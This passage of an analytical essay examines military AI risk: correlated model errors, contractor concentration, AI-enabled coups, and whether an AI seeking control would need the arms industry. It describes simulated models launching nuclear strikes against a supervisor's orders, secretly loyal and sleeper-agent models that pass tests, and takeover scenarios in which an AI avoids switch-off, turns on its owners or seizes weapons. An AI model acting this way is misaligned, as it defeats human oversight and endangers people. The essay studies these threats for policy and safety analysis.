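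Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) asked three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to estimate the chances of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 means the errors move exactly together. Likely reasons include overlapping training data, similar tuning with human feedback, and similar designs. The exact correlations are uncertain because the models may have seen some of the outcomes in their training data.

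Simulated crises provide evidence closer to military decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models acted as national leaders. All five tended to escalate the conflict, sometimes suddenly, although peaceful actions were more common and nuclear strikes were rare. Xu and colleagues found similar dangers in twelve newer models, including nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's orders. The settings were artificial, and several of the models are now old. Still, if two rival headquarters relied on models that tend to escalate, each side's actions could make the other's fears seem justified.

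*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that measuring how much of this agreement is excessive requires a baseline for how often independent models would agree, and that the result also depends on which models and questions are compared. Even models whose makers shared nothing might agree because a question is easy or hard for all of them. For example, a badly camouflaged decoy might fool none of them, and a very good one might fool them all.

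This objection matters more for choosing a remedy than for estimating the damage. If every drone attacks the decoy, the loss is the same whether the cause was shared training data or a good decoy. But changing suppliers helps only if the cause was shared training data. If the decoy was good, the drones need a different kind of sensor or a person who knows what should be there.

Models can make different errors without being less accurate. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), which studies the limits on training accurate models that don't fail together, cites earlier work showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. The Pentagon could look for such models, but it would have to test them for shared failures, which a separate accuracy score for each model would not reveal.

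### What segmentation and staged updates can prevent

The usual reply is that military systems are better protected than an airline's computers. The armed forces keep networks apart so that trouble in one does not spread to the next, a practice called segmentation. They also test software before putting it on weapons, and they can install updates in stages, starting with a few units.

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 is some evidence for this reply. CrowdStrike does business with the Pentagon, as Breaking Defense (2024) noted. Yet General Charles Q. Brown, then the country's top military officer, said he had seen reports of "no impact on DOD operations", according to Gulf News' *US federal agencies hit in outage caused by CrowdStrike glitch*. Brown was relying on early reports, however, and DefenseScoop's *DOD ‘monitoring’ networks in wake of CrowdStrike outage* says the Pentagon declined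 to discuss the state of its networks. It is also unclear whether segmentation protected the military or its important computers didn't use CrowdStrike's software.

Staged updates work best against accidents with immediate effects. If the Air Force updates ten of its 1,000 wingmen and all ten crash, the other 990 still have the old version. CrowdStrike adopted staged updates after its failure and gave customers more control over when to install them. Staging would probably have limited the damage in July, but it would not have exposed the underlying error in February, when the company released the mismatched code and nothing happened.

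These defences are weaker against the other two dangers. The compromised SolarWinds software ran for months before anyone detected it, far longer than most staged updates would last. A recognition model may work perfectly in the first ten drones to receive it until they encounter the kind of truck it misidentifies. Segmentation does not help much if every network installs the same update. In a war, an air force whose drones face new jamming will also want to update all of them quickly.

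Recent audits suggest gaps in the testing itself. Mesch (2025), in *DOT&E*, reported that the test office saw "no improvement" in how the F-35 programme developed and tested software, and the office reached a similar conclusion in March 2026. The programme carried out only three of the nine cybersecurity tests planned for fiscal 2025, mainly because the test team had lost so many people. For these tests it provided only permanently grounded jets that it also used to develop software, and the risk of disrupting that work limited what testers could try. The programme had fixed many earlier weaknesses, but the tests found new ones.

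The F-35 programme office had defended its record a year earlier, saying that it had successfully tested the security of the jet's logistics system, strengthened its hardware and improved monitoring, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Pentagon Report*. That is a partial answer, because the logistics system runs on the ground and the auditors also wanted more realistic tests of the aircraft. The Pentagon also doesn't know how often pilots have to restart the jet's mission systems in flight, because the logistics system does not record restarts automatically and pilots often fail to report them.

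Fewer people now check weapons independently of their makers. In 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered cuts at DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, which he expected to save $300 million a year. The office went from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). It also removed 90 of the 173 programmes on its oversight list. Some of these had ended or merged with others, so the number removed overstates the loss of oversight. But the remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, sometimes in fields they did not know well. GAO found a risk but did not identify any faulty weapon that had reached troops as a result, as Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* notes.

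DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) proposes to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between tests by the contractor, the developers and the eventual users. Combining the tests could reveal problems earlier, when they are cheaper to fix. But it could also make the checks less independent if government testers rely on the contractor's data and assumptions, as CrowdStrike's automatic check relied on the mistaken number 21.

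Using AI for more of the checking could have the same drawback. When Kim and colleagues had one language model grade others, it overrated the weaker ones because it marked their wrong answers correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

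## Whether concentration makes it easier for a small group to seize power

Someone who could change the software in thousands of weapons might disable them or, if the weapons could fight without soldiers, use them to take over the government.

Concentrated weapons production probably makes it only slightly easier for a small group to seize power. Today's weapons take more people to operate than a small group has, and a president, who already commands the armed forces, would hardly need a contractor's help to misuse them. Concentration among AI developers could matter much more, but only if militaries come to rely on machines far more than they do now.

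### Coups without supporters

In an AI-enabled coup, a small group relies on advanced AI to seize state power. It could be a military coup, in which officers seize power from the government, or an executive coup, in which a leader already in office removes the limits that courts, legislators and officials place on their power. The leaders of a company could also attempt one.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the AI strategy research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy running. Any of these people can refuse. If AI could do all of their work, a leader could seize power without winning anyone over.

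The argument is about future AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Davidson and his co-authors wrote in April 2025 that such AI was far beyond what existed then, but that many researchers thought it could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. They identify three risk factors.

Singular loyalty is open obedience to one leader. For example, a military in a hurry might train its robots to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. The robots might then carry out an illegal order that many soldiers would refuse.

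A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve a person or group other than its declared users. The system could pass its tests and work normally for years before acting on that loyalty.

Exclusive access means only a few people can use the most capable AI. Anyone trying to stop them from seizing power would have to use weaker tools to plan, investigate and protect computers.

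These risks can reinforce one another. A chief executive with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to create secret loyalties that outside auditors can't find. That AI could then build the same loyalties into its successors, including some that help design weapons.

So far, secret loyalties are mostly hypothetical. Researchers have trained "sleeper agent" models that hide their aims until they can act on them, but Forethought thinks the deception developers can currently train into AI is basic and easy to discover. It cites an experiment by Marks and colleagues in which auditors who had a model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. A military that buys finished software without the training data would be in the same position as the team that failed.

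### How few soldiers a coup has needed

Some coups have succeeded with very small forces. Forethought's examples include 150 soldiers in Gabon in the 1960s, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and 10 in Ghana in 1981, though French troops restored Gabon's president within days. None of these countries was an established democracy with a huge military, so the figures are poor evidence of how many troops a coup in Washington would need.

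Still, plotters do not have to outgun the whole army. Davidson explains why in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers rarely want to fight their own colleagues, and they want to end up on the winning side. If most of them believe that a coup has already succeeded, they will go along with it, even if most would have preferred the old government, because nobody can safely ask what the others prefer.

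American soldiers expect one another to uphold the Constitution. This currently protects the United States from a coup, because an officer who ordered one would probably have no support.

Davidson thinks automated forces could make it easier for a small group to seize power. He argues that if 10 percent of the military's machines were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the 10 percent would be enough. That seems plausible for a force made up entirely of machines. But if the other 90 percent included tens of thousands of people, some might fight back, and the plotters couldn't program them to stay out of it.

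### Four ways to misuse military AI

Forethought describes four ways in which someone could use military AI in a coup. A leader could order the machines to carry it out, if their designers had made them follow the leader's orders even when those orders broke the law. A developer could build a secret loyalty into the machines. A group with far better hacking tools than anyone else could disable some of the machines and take over the rest. Or someone could have AI design and build a new force in secret. The first three require the military to have already deployed many autonomous weapons.

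The Pentagon would test any autonomous weapons it bought, but tests at the time of purchase may come too late to catch a secret loyalty. The loyalty could originate years earlier, in the AI that a company uses for its own research. If one company were far ahead, it might also be the only one with the expertise to check its own products.

Buying from several contractors would not necessarily help. In a footnote, Davidson and his co-authors point out that many contractors might use the leading company's AI to design their weapons because they could not compete otherwise. The AI could then put the same loyalty, or the same security hole, into all the weapons. The AI developer would be the single point of failure. A country could have this problem with fifty weapons makers, or avoid it with five if they used different AI.

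A head of state could also abuse the purchasing process to build up a personal guard. Davidson and his co-authors give the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, as an example of procurement with less oversight. They do not suggest that anyone has misused it.

The secret build-up is the only one of the four that depends on how quickly factories can produce weapons. Today, as Forethought acknowledges, building a significant force is slow and visible. L3Harris's new rocket motor plant took more than three years. AI that could do both the engineering and the factory work might shorten that a great deal. But while *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, it also argues that gains would be slower where research depends on lengthy or expensive experiments. Rocket motors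 need repeated test firings, so a secret army would more likely consist of small drones than large missiles. The five largest contractors do not dominate the small-drone market.

### Where weapons contractors come in

The idea that concentration among weapons contractors makes a coup easier goes further than *AI-Enabled Coups*. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Automated forces can coerce people without soldiers' consent.
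2. Whoever builds or updates these forces can influence whom they obey.
3. Few firms build them.
4. So someone planning a coup has fewer people to recruit, deceive or replace.

The claims about consent and about AI developers' influence come directly from Forethought. Extending the claim about influence to companies that build aircraft and missiles is an inference, and so is the conclusion. Whether few firms build automated forces can be settled by counting them, and the answer depends on the weapon.

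Davidson came closest to making this argument when AXRP host Daniel Filan asked him whether weapons makers had ever used their own products to stage a coup. Davidson knew of no such case and suggested two reasons. Weapons need soldiers to operate them, and those soldiers are trained by the military and strongly committed to the rule of law. The several suppliers would also all have to collude. He thinks AI could remove both obstacles, because autonomous weapons would not need soldiers and perhaps only one, two or three companies would have the most powerful AI.

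His point about collusion supports the idea that fewer suppliers mean more danger. But the concentration that worries him is in AI. The Army already buys its PAC-3 interceptors from one company and its tanks from one plant, and neither monopoly lets the supplier command any Army unit.

### Machines that cannot refuse

American soldiers must refuse clearly illegal orders. Whether they should ever refuse on broader grounds is more controversial. In an exchange on Lawfare, Parsons (2025) argues that a politically neutral military must disobey civilian leaders in some extraordinary circumstances, while Kori Schake and Jason Smith strongly disagree. A machine will refuse only if its designers have built refusal into it. According to Forethought, today's military AI follows instructions, and human operators are responsible for checking that the instructions are legal.

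Most existing American weapons are not autonomous, and any of the people who operate or service them could refuse to take part in a coup. An Abrams tank has a crew of four. An F-35 needs a pilot and a large ground crew, and even the planned drone wingmen will depend on people to arm and refuel them.

Many advanced weapons are also unsuitable for controlling a population. A PAC-3 missile can destroy an aircraft, but a group can't use it to guard a ministry or arrest a judge. A group that threatened to bomb its own capital might frighten officials but still fail to get them to do their jobs.

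Davidson and his co-authors could reply that the whole military need not be automated. If a few battalions have been enough to seize power in the past, a few battalions of robots might be enough in the future, provided the rest of the military stood aside. Companies are already trying to build such robots. A co-founder of Foundation, which wants to make AI-directed robot soldiers, called it a "moral imperative" to send them to war in place of people, according to the Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* But this is a company's ambition, and an army would still have to buy the robots in large numbers.

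It is therefore reasonable to predict that machines will be able to coerce people without soldiers' consent, but this is mostly untrue of the weapons in service in 2026. The amount of human help that autonomous weapons need is a better sign of whether this is changing than the number of weapons. A hundred drones that can recharge, rearm and move by themselves are more dangerous in this respect than a thousand that need a thousand willing technicians.

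### Who decides whom a weapon obeys

Contractors do not keep the weapons they build. Once the government accepts a missile, the manufacturer has no launcher, crew or authority to fire it. To take part in a coup, the company would need control over weapons the armed forces already hold.

A supplier could gain some of that control through software updates, but the military decides whether to install them, and the supplier normally can't reach a weapon's own computer during a mission. A disloyal supplier would therefore have to hide its changes in advance and hope that testing didn't find them.

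Making a weapon fail is also much easier than making it follow someone else's orders. A hidden fault might stop a drone from recognising its target. To turn the drone against the government, plotters would need it to accept orders from outside the chain of command, distinguish them from everyone else and keep working with equipment they did not control.

Davidson raises a similar difficulty on AXRP. He thinks hundreds of specialised systems would probably run different pieces of equipment, rather than a general AI model controlling every drone directly. A plotter would have to keep hidden control over enough of these systems while other people examined the designs. Reviewers at the military contractors might notice something wrong, he says, and so might security officials who are already looking for Chinese spies. He thinks the task might be impossible.

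In that scenario, engineers at Lockheed Martin or General Dynamics who check an AI company's work could discover a secret loyalty in its AI before the AI reached a weapon. This check would be much weaker if the contractors had replaced those engineers with the same company's AI.

So the claim that builders can influence whom weapons obey is strongest for companies whose software makes decisions and verifies orders. It is much weaker for airframe makers and hardly applies to rocket motor makers. A sole motor supplier could hold up production for years without gaining any say over who fires the missile.

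### Few companies, many people

The suppliers that matter for control of an automated force are those whose software could direct many weapons without people. One company could supply most of that software for the Air Force's drone wingmen by late 2027, although the programme started with six candidates.

Forethought found that the most capable general AI models also came from very few companies. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever achieved the top score on a well-known test of difficult science questions. Davidson and his co-authors expect the number of leading developers to shrink, mainly because training costs are rising. But they acknowledge that one database of the most expensive models lists four developers from 2000 to 2020 and more than twenty since then.

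Even if only one company builds a weapon, a plotter may have to deceive or recruit a great many people. Lockheed Martin alone has more than 100,000 employees. Suppose that each person who learned of a plot had a 5 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that a plot known to *n* people stayed secret would be

0.95ⁿ

Suppose each person who knows about a plot has a 5 percent chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that it stays secret is about 60 percent with 10 people and less than 1 percent with 100. The 5 percent is invented, and real colleagues influence one another, but the number of companies does not enter the calculation. A plot that needed 100 willing engineers would be about as hard to keep secret whether they worked for one company or for five.

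A small group trying to seize power does gain some advantages from working through a single employer, whose boss can choose who works on a project, dismiss anyone who asks awkward questions and present a suspicious change as routine. Engineers who don't know what they are helping with can't report it. SolarWinds, for instance, sent its customers Russian spy software for months without realising it.

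Government inspectors are another obstacle, but they mostly look for defects, and a secret loyalty would not necessarily cause any. The 2025 cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office also made every contractor's weapons a little easier to tamper with, regardless of how concentrated the industry was.

Automation could reduce the number of people a plotter needs much more than a merger would. If AI did the engineering and only two people knew about the plot, the chance of keeping it secret in the example would be about 90 percent. This is why Forethought worries about AI companies that replace their own researchers with AI. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that a plotter needs fewer people at a company with hardly any human engineers left, but the small number of contractors isn't enough to support that conclusion.

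### Force without public support

A group that seizes power by force still needs people to collect taxes, run the ports and keep the electricity on, and they may refuse if they consider the government illegitimate. On AXRP, Davidson recalls a military regime in Ghana that became so unpopular throughout society that it returned the country to more democratic rule.

He replies that sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people who refuse to cooperate. A strike would lose much of its force if machines could do the strikers' jobs. But that would require automating much of the economy, a far larger task than automating some of the army. Until then, a group with a few thousand combat robots could capture the government and still be unable to run the country.

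Legitimacy also affects how much force a leader needs. Davidson expects that a president with a robot army would use as little force as possible, so that people would keep seeing the presidency as legitimate. The president could ignore one legal limit after another, and the robots would matter mainly because everyone knew that protesters and soldiers could no longer stop the president. People who run a weapons factory don't get that legitimacy from controlling it, so they would have to rely much more on open force.

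### A president, a contractor and an AI company

Three kinds of people might try to use automated weapons to seize power, and each would start with something the others lack. The entries on concentrated production are inferences.

| | Head of state | Contractor's leadership | AI company's leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already has | Lawful command of the armed forces, and an elected office | The designs and some of the software for particular weapons | Early access to the most capable AI |
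| Still needs | Soldiers and officials who will break the law, or machines to replace them | Authority over weapons in service, and help from other suppliers | Weapons, and a loyalty that nobody detects |
| Shortest route | Openly require military AI to obey the president | Hide control in the software of its own weapons | Hide a loyalty in AI that others use to design or run weapons |
| Gain from concentrated weapons production | Fewer companies to pressure | More weapons within one company's reach | Fewer independent engineers checking its work |

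The president has the most direct route to seizing power. Davidson points out on AXRP that a president could openly argue that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief, just as drones have always obeyed their operators. He thinks this would violate the intention of the Constitution, which limits the president's control of the military, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it. Nobody would need to conceal anything, so auditors would have no secret to uncover.

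Davidson also considers mature democracies better protected against military coups than against leaders who gradually dismantle the limits on their own power. He gives Venezuela and Hungary as examples of such backsliding. Neither case depended on AI, and a concentrated weapons industry plays no part in his account of either.

With fewer contractors, a president has fewer chief executives to persuade, and a company that lives almost entirely on Pentagon orders will find it hard to say no. But a sole supplier that does refuse is difficult to replace. The Pentagon was able to exclude Anthropic over its limits on military use partly because competitors offered similar models. A president who wanted software without legal safeguards might therefore prefer a market with several suppliers, since only one of them would have to agree.

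A contractor's leaders have the weakest position of the three, because a company like Lockheed Martin makes missiles but has no troops to fire them. The precedents in the interview all involved armed people. Davidson mentions the American fruit companies that helped to bring about coups in poor countries, but they relied on those countries' soldiers. The Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin had his own troops when he marched towards Moscow in 2023, and he still gave up.

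A contractor would be better placed to seize power if it supplied every layer of an automated force. Anduril, for example, makes drones, the software that flies them and a platform for commanding them. It therefore has more of the necessary parts than a far larger company that builds only the vehicle. But in 2026 its drones still had to work with aircraft, communications and soldiers that it did not control, and there is no evidence that Anduril or any other contractor plans to seize power.

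An AI company's leaders would have the most powerful AI before anyone else, but they would have difficulty keeping its secret loyalty to them hidden. Davidson notes that a test invented five years later could expose the loyalty in a stored copy of the model, and that training data records might reveal it sooner. The company would also have to get its AI into a large part of the military. If a rival's AI controlled half of the forces, he says, it would be much less clear that a coup could succeed.

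Concentrated weapons production would help an AI company seize power mainly by reducing the number of independent engineers who might spot a problem. The effect would be small if most contractors already used the same model for design and checking, because having more contractors would then add few independent checks.

Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent, a figure he calls "very made up". To explain it, he imagines two uncertain steps with a 40 percent chance each, which would give 16 percent, then wonders whether the total should be higher because either a president or a company could attempt a coup. He gives no separate estimate for weapons contractors. Since there is no record of past AI-enabled coups to check the figure against, it is best read as a sign of how seriously he takes the danger.

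Filan suggested that an AI company's leaders might hold back because an AI that could deceive everyone else on their behalf might also be deceiving them. Davidson was not persuaded that this would stop a determined company, which could teach its AI to pass outsiders' tests while keeping better tests for itself. But he agreed that companies worried about being deceived would be slower to put their AI into the military. An executive who trusted the wrong AI could end up giving it control of the weapons, which it could then use to pursue its own goals.

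## Whether an AI system seeking control would need the arms industry

In an AI takeover, an AI system seizes decisive power for its own goals, not for any person or group. Such a system would probably not need Lockheed Martin's or RTX's factories to attempt a takeover. These factories produce weapons slowly, depend on many other companies, and make weapons that mostly need human crews. An AI might instead use weapons that armies already have, convert civilian factories, or gain power through companies and governments without any weapons.

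Researchers disagree about how likely an AI takeover is. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers. Just over half gave at least a 10 percent chance that humans would go extinct, or lose power in a similarly permanent way, because they failed to control future AI.

### Why an AI might seek military power

Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* that almost any AI with far-reaching goals would try to become a military power. They start from Omohundro's idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as gathering resources and staying switched on, because these help achieve nearly any goal.

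If an AI's goals cover the whole Earth, they will eventually conflict with someone else's. Turchin and Denkenberger list the likely opponents as national governments, teams building rival AIs, the rival AIs themselves, and the AI's owners, who could switch it off. To be sure of reaching its goals, the AI would need the means to defeat all of them. Turchin and Denkenberger think this applies even to a benevolent AI, which would want to protect people from other AIs.

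Turchin and Denkenberger's conclusion is less dramatic than it sounds, because they define militarization very broadly. It includes creating anything that can kill an opponent or change the opponent's will without negotiation, so hacking tools and propaganda count as well as missiles. Their argument also leaves out AI systems with limited goals. They think an AI with no need to dominate the world would probably have little effect on it.

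In their view, an AI's need for ordinary weapons would depend on how quickly it outgrew its rivals. An AI far ahead of everyone else might win with small or hidden means. If progress were slower, several AIs of similar strength would exist at once, and each would have to invest more in destructive hardware. They calculate that if 1,000 teams were each to succeed at a random time within a year, the second AI would appear about eight hours after the first. But they concede that most AI teams are not trying to build general AI.

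Turchin and Denkenberger also think that an AI would do better with human allies than in revolt. An AI that rebelled early would have to escape and improve itself at the same time. Escaping is easier for a small program focused on the outside world, while self-improvement takes a large program and a lot of time. Rebelling would also turn its creators against it, when they could have helped if it crashed. An AI whose owners wanted to dominate others would avoid these problems, so they expect a military or military-minded project to win, though the AI could still turn on its owners afterwards.

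This seems plausible for an early period when the AI still depends on people, but it is less clear that those people would be soldiers. Turchin and Denkenberger acknowledge that private companies were leading AI development, and they expect governments to take over civilian research once its military value becomes obvious, as happened at the start of the Manhattan Project. The Pentagon's failure to get Claude on its own terms is some evidence that such a takeover would not go smoothly.

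### What Yampolskiy wrote

Turchin and Denkenberger contrast their view with that of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who edited the book that includes their chapter. By their account, he thinks an AI is unlikely to build its own military infrastructure, because people would see it, and would probably seize existing nuclear weapons or build very small weapons, perhaps biological ones, instead.

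*Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) says that military action is hard to hide and that an AI is "very unlikely" to use weapons against people unless everything else has failed. In that case, it might use nuclear weapons, hijacked military drones or engineered germs. The paper is about AI deliberately designed to do harm, but any AI that people could still switch off would have the same reason to avoid attention.

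The two positions are therefore easier to reconcile than they seem, because people would notice a robot army that nobody had ordered, but an AI would not need to hide one that a defence ministry had paid for.

### Power without weapons

Pistono and Yampolskiy expect a malevolent AI to start by selling its services. Companies would use it because it cost less than human workers, and it could come to control power stations, transport, food markets and finance. It might operate through a network of ordinary-looking companies where each employee knew only their own part of the work. It could also lobby legislators and spread false information to turn governments against one another.

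They suggest that such a network could dominate the market within a decade, but offer no calculation to support this. Competitors, regulators and tax authorities would also have years to notice something odd.

People might also give up control without being tricked. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) surveys the views of experts who worry that organisations will hand more and more decisions to AI because it is faster and cheaper, until switching it off would mean stopping something essential. Armed forces are especially exposed to this pressure because commanders may fear that if they make every decision themselves, they will lose to an enemy who does not.

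The number of missile makers is irrelevant to an AI that gains power in these ways. Running a large weapons contractor would give it some political influence, but so would running a bank or a cloud computing company.

An AI would still need some industry to stay in power, because it runs on chips and electricity. Turchin and Denkenberger say that an AI staging a global catastrophe to eliminate its rivals would need an independent energy source and a safe location. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for how governments should handle AI far more capable than people, describes the world's supply of high-end AI chips as dependent on Taiwan alone. An AI that had lost human help would eventually need replacement chips, so losing Taiwan's chip factories would probably hurt it more than losing every missile plant in the United States.

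### Weapons already in service

An AI that resorted to force could get it fastest from weapons already in the field. It would need either permission to command them or a way to break into their systems. It would have little need to break in if armed forces grant as much permission as Turchin and Denkenberger expect. They think future military AI will plan strategy, control drones and ships directly, and form part of the systems that warn of a nuclear attack.

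Pistono and Yampolskiy think that a sufficiently advanced AI could also obtain nuclear weapons "with ease". They count about 10,000 worldwide, many in ageing and badly secured facilities, and cite scandals among launch officers and an 82-year-old who exposed security lapses at nuclear sites. These cases show that guards can fail, but entering a site is much easier than detonating a warhead, and an AI without a body would need people or robots even to enter.

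Concentration among contractors would help an AI use existing weapons mainly if it led to more weapons running the same software. Even then, most weapons still need crews, whom the AI would have to deceive or persuade.

### Factories that already make weapons

An AI would need factories only if the fighting lasted long enough to use up existing weapons, or if those weapons were unsuitable. Turchin and Denkenberger list making new weapons as a likely task of military AI. They worry that it might be unexpectedly good at this, just as the nuclear programme of the 1940s led to far more powerful bombs than its founders had planned. In that case, the army itself would have put the AI in charge of production.

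Running a weapons plant without permission would be much harder for an AI system. In 2026, AI agents under test entered outside companies' computer systems, which is evidence that they can exploit weak computer security. An intruder in the PAC-3 plant's network might stop the line or corrupt its records. To keep missiles coming, it would also need workers and suppliers to cooperate month after month, and the 2026 intrusions did not test whether AI agents could secure that cooperation.

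Ordering weapons under a false identity would also be hard. A disguised company like the ones Pistono and Yampolskiy imagine could buy car parts without attracting attention. But the US government controls who can buy interceptors, and the authorities would investigate a new company that asked for 600 of them.

Contractor concentration mostly hinders an AI trying to produce weapons. Having only one manager to deceive might help at first, but a sole supplier of motors could stop production by refusing to deliver. Concentration would help an AI that only wanted to prevent its opponents from replacing their losses, but not until their stocks ran low.

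### Car plants that built fighters

An AI might avoid the arms industry by converting civilian factories to make weapons. General Motors converted factories for the US Navy in 1942, with full government support.

The Navy wanted the aircraft maker Grumman to develop a new fighter, the Hellcat, but Grumman lacked the facilities to do that and also build enough of its existing Wildcats, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command. General Motors had stopped making cars and had idle plants on the East Coast. The company founded its Eastern Aircraft Division on January 21, 1942, at first to make spare parts, according to History of War's *Eastern Aircraft Division FM-1 Wildcat*.

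On April 18 the division received a contract for 1,800 Wildcats, and the first one flew on August 31, a little over seven months after the division was founded. However, according to In Flight USA's *Aviation Ancestry* (2013), the first aircraft came from a batch of ten that Grumman had supplied partly assembled so that General Motors' staff could learn how to build them.

General Motors built more than 5,000 of the 7,860 Wildcats, according to Smithsonian magazine, as well as most of the Navy's Avenger torpedo bombers. It averaged about 140 Wildcats a month over the three years from the first flight to the end of the war.

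General Motors found it difficult to convert its car plants to build Wildcat fighters, even though the plants were idle, the government was paying and the aircraft's designer was willing to teach. General Aviation News (2020) describes the materials and engineering of cars and aircraft as vastly different. The assembly plant in Linden, New Jersey, was too small for the planned programme, and General Motors had to organise engineering, manufacturing and assembly almost as though it were starting a new company, according to *From Building Buicks to Bombers During WWII*. The Wildcat was also a far simpler aircraft than the F-35.

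A very capable AI might replace Grumman's teachers and shorten the months of learning. But it could not hide a factory producing 140 fighters a month, so it would need the government's cooperation or already be strong enough to do without it.

Small drones would be easier to hide. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that one deadly, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth could fit in a large aircraft hangar, and suggests that someone might therefore build them quickly and in secret. But making the drones would be harder than storing them. The calculation assumes ten billion drones, and a factory producing ten million a year would take a thousand years to make that many.

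Contractor concentration would probably make it slightly harder to convert civilian factories to making complex weapons, because fewer companies would have engineers who could teach the work. Concentration hardly matters for small drones. Many countries depend on Chinese manufacturers for important drone and robot components, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, so the shortage of these components that an AI would face has little to do with the five American firms.

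### How fast industry could grow

Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of how industry could limit even a superintelligent AI, one much better than people at nearly all mental work. The AI might design a defence against a retaliatory nuclear strike, but how fast a country could build it could still depend on the country's "preexisting industrial capacity". Their example is about a state that uses AI, but an AI acting for itself would also need someone or something to make the parts.

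The opposing view is that industry could grow very fast. Today, extra machines are of limited use without extra workers. If robots could do the work, factories could build more robots and more factories, and the supply of workers would no longer limit growth.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of automated factories that can each build another factory in two years. If three-quarters of them do so, the total grows by 75 percent every two years and doubles about every two and a half years. Robots might spread faster. If a $100,000 robot worked five times as many hours as an employee earning $50,000, it would do $250,000 worth of work a year. After $25,000 in running costs, it would pay for itself in less than six months.

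Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect three stages. AI would first direct human workers, then robots would replace them, and finally extremely small machines would build things with great precision. The first stage might raise physical output about tenfold. *The industrial explosion*, an online version of the same work, assumes that workers become twice as productive, organisations three times as productive and manual workers twice as numerous, which multiplies to twelve and is rounded to ten. Davidson and Hadshar stress how uncertain these three guesses are.

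Other forecasts vary widely. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses standard data on American industry to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares the economist Acemoglu's forecast of a modest effect with Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast of a drastic one.

| Source | Condition | Growth |
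|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* | AI has a modest effect | About 1.25% extra GDP in total over ten years |
| Aschenbrenner, in the same paper | AI becomes superintelligent | GDP could grow by 30% a year or more |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | Automated factories build more factories | Factories double about every 2.5 years |
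| Davidson and Hadshar | AI directs human workers | Physical output grows tenfold within a few years |
| Davidson and Hadshar | Robots replace human workers | Robots and factories double about once a year |
| Binder | The economy is fully automated | Output doubles roughly every year |

Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for output doubling every week in the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*. Several of the fast estimates come from Forethought, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Davidson and Hadshar call theirs a rough research note. Binder's estimate is more independent, but it too describes an economy that robots already run. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, today's general-purpose robots are about as dextrous as an extremely drunk person.

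Wartime production partly supports the first stage. Smithsonian magazine reports that American aircraft engine makers had increased their yearly output tenfold by 1945. But they could draw workers and materials from the rest of the economy, which an entire economy cannot do.

Even very fast growth would make little difference to a short conflict. If output doubled every year, it would be only about 6 percent higher after a month. The claim that industry limits an AI's speed therefore holds unless growth is extreme or the period is much longer. Doubling every week, for example, would make output sixteen times higher after four weeks.

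Interceptor production gives a sense of how long that period might be. Amadori and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's prediction that robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Even a thousand for each of 100 missiles would be 100,000 interceptors. At 650 a year, producing that many PAC-3s would take about 154 years. If production doubled every year, the factories would reach the total during the eighth year. The PAC-3 cannot stop intercontinental missiles, and interceptors capable of stopping them would be harder to make.

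Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI takeover, doubts that an AI would need rapid economic growth to take control. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes his expectation that the economy will grow at an ordinary 5 percent a year until everyone suddenly dies. If he is right, limits on what factories can produce, now or in the future, would not hold an AI back. But his scenario requires a weapon that an AI could make without much industry and that would kill everyone almost at once, and nobody has shown that such a weapon is possible.

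A slower expansion of industry would give people time to react. Hendrycks and colleagues expect countries to sabotage rivals' AI projects that threaten them, through cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. Turchin and Denkenberger warn that a country falling behind might attack AI facilities or chip factories. An AI expanding industry against everyone's wishes would have to survive such attacks for years.

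Rapid growth is more likely if governments want it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a country that waived permits and grew as fast as possible would soon have most of the world's industry, pressuring others to follow. By the time robots could double output every year, people might already have put AI in charge of mines, power stations and factories of every kind. If so, an AI seeking control would have no reason to start with a missile plant.

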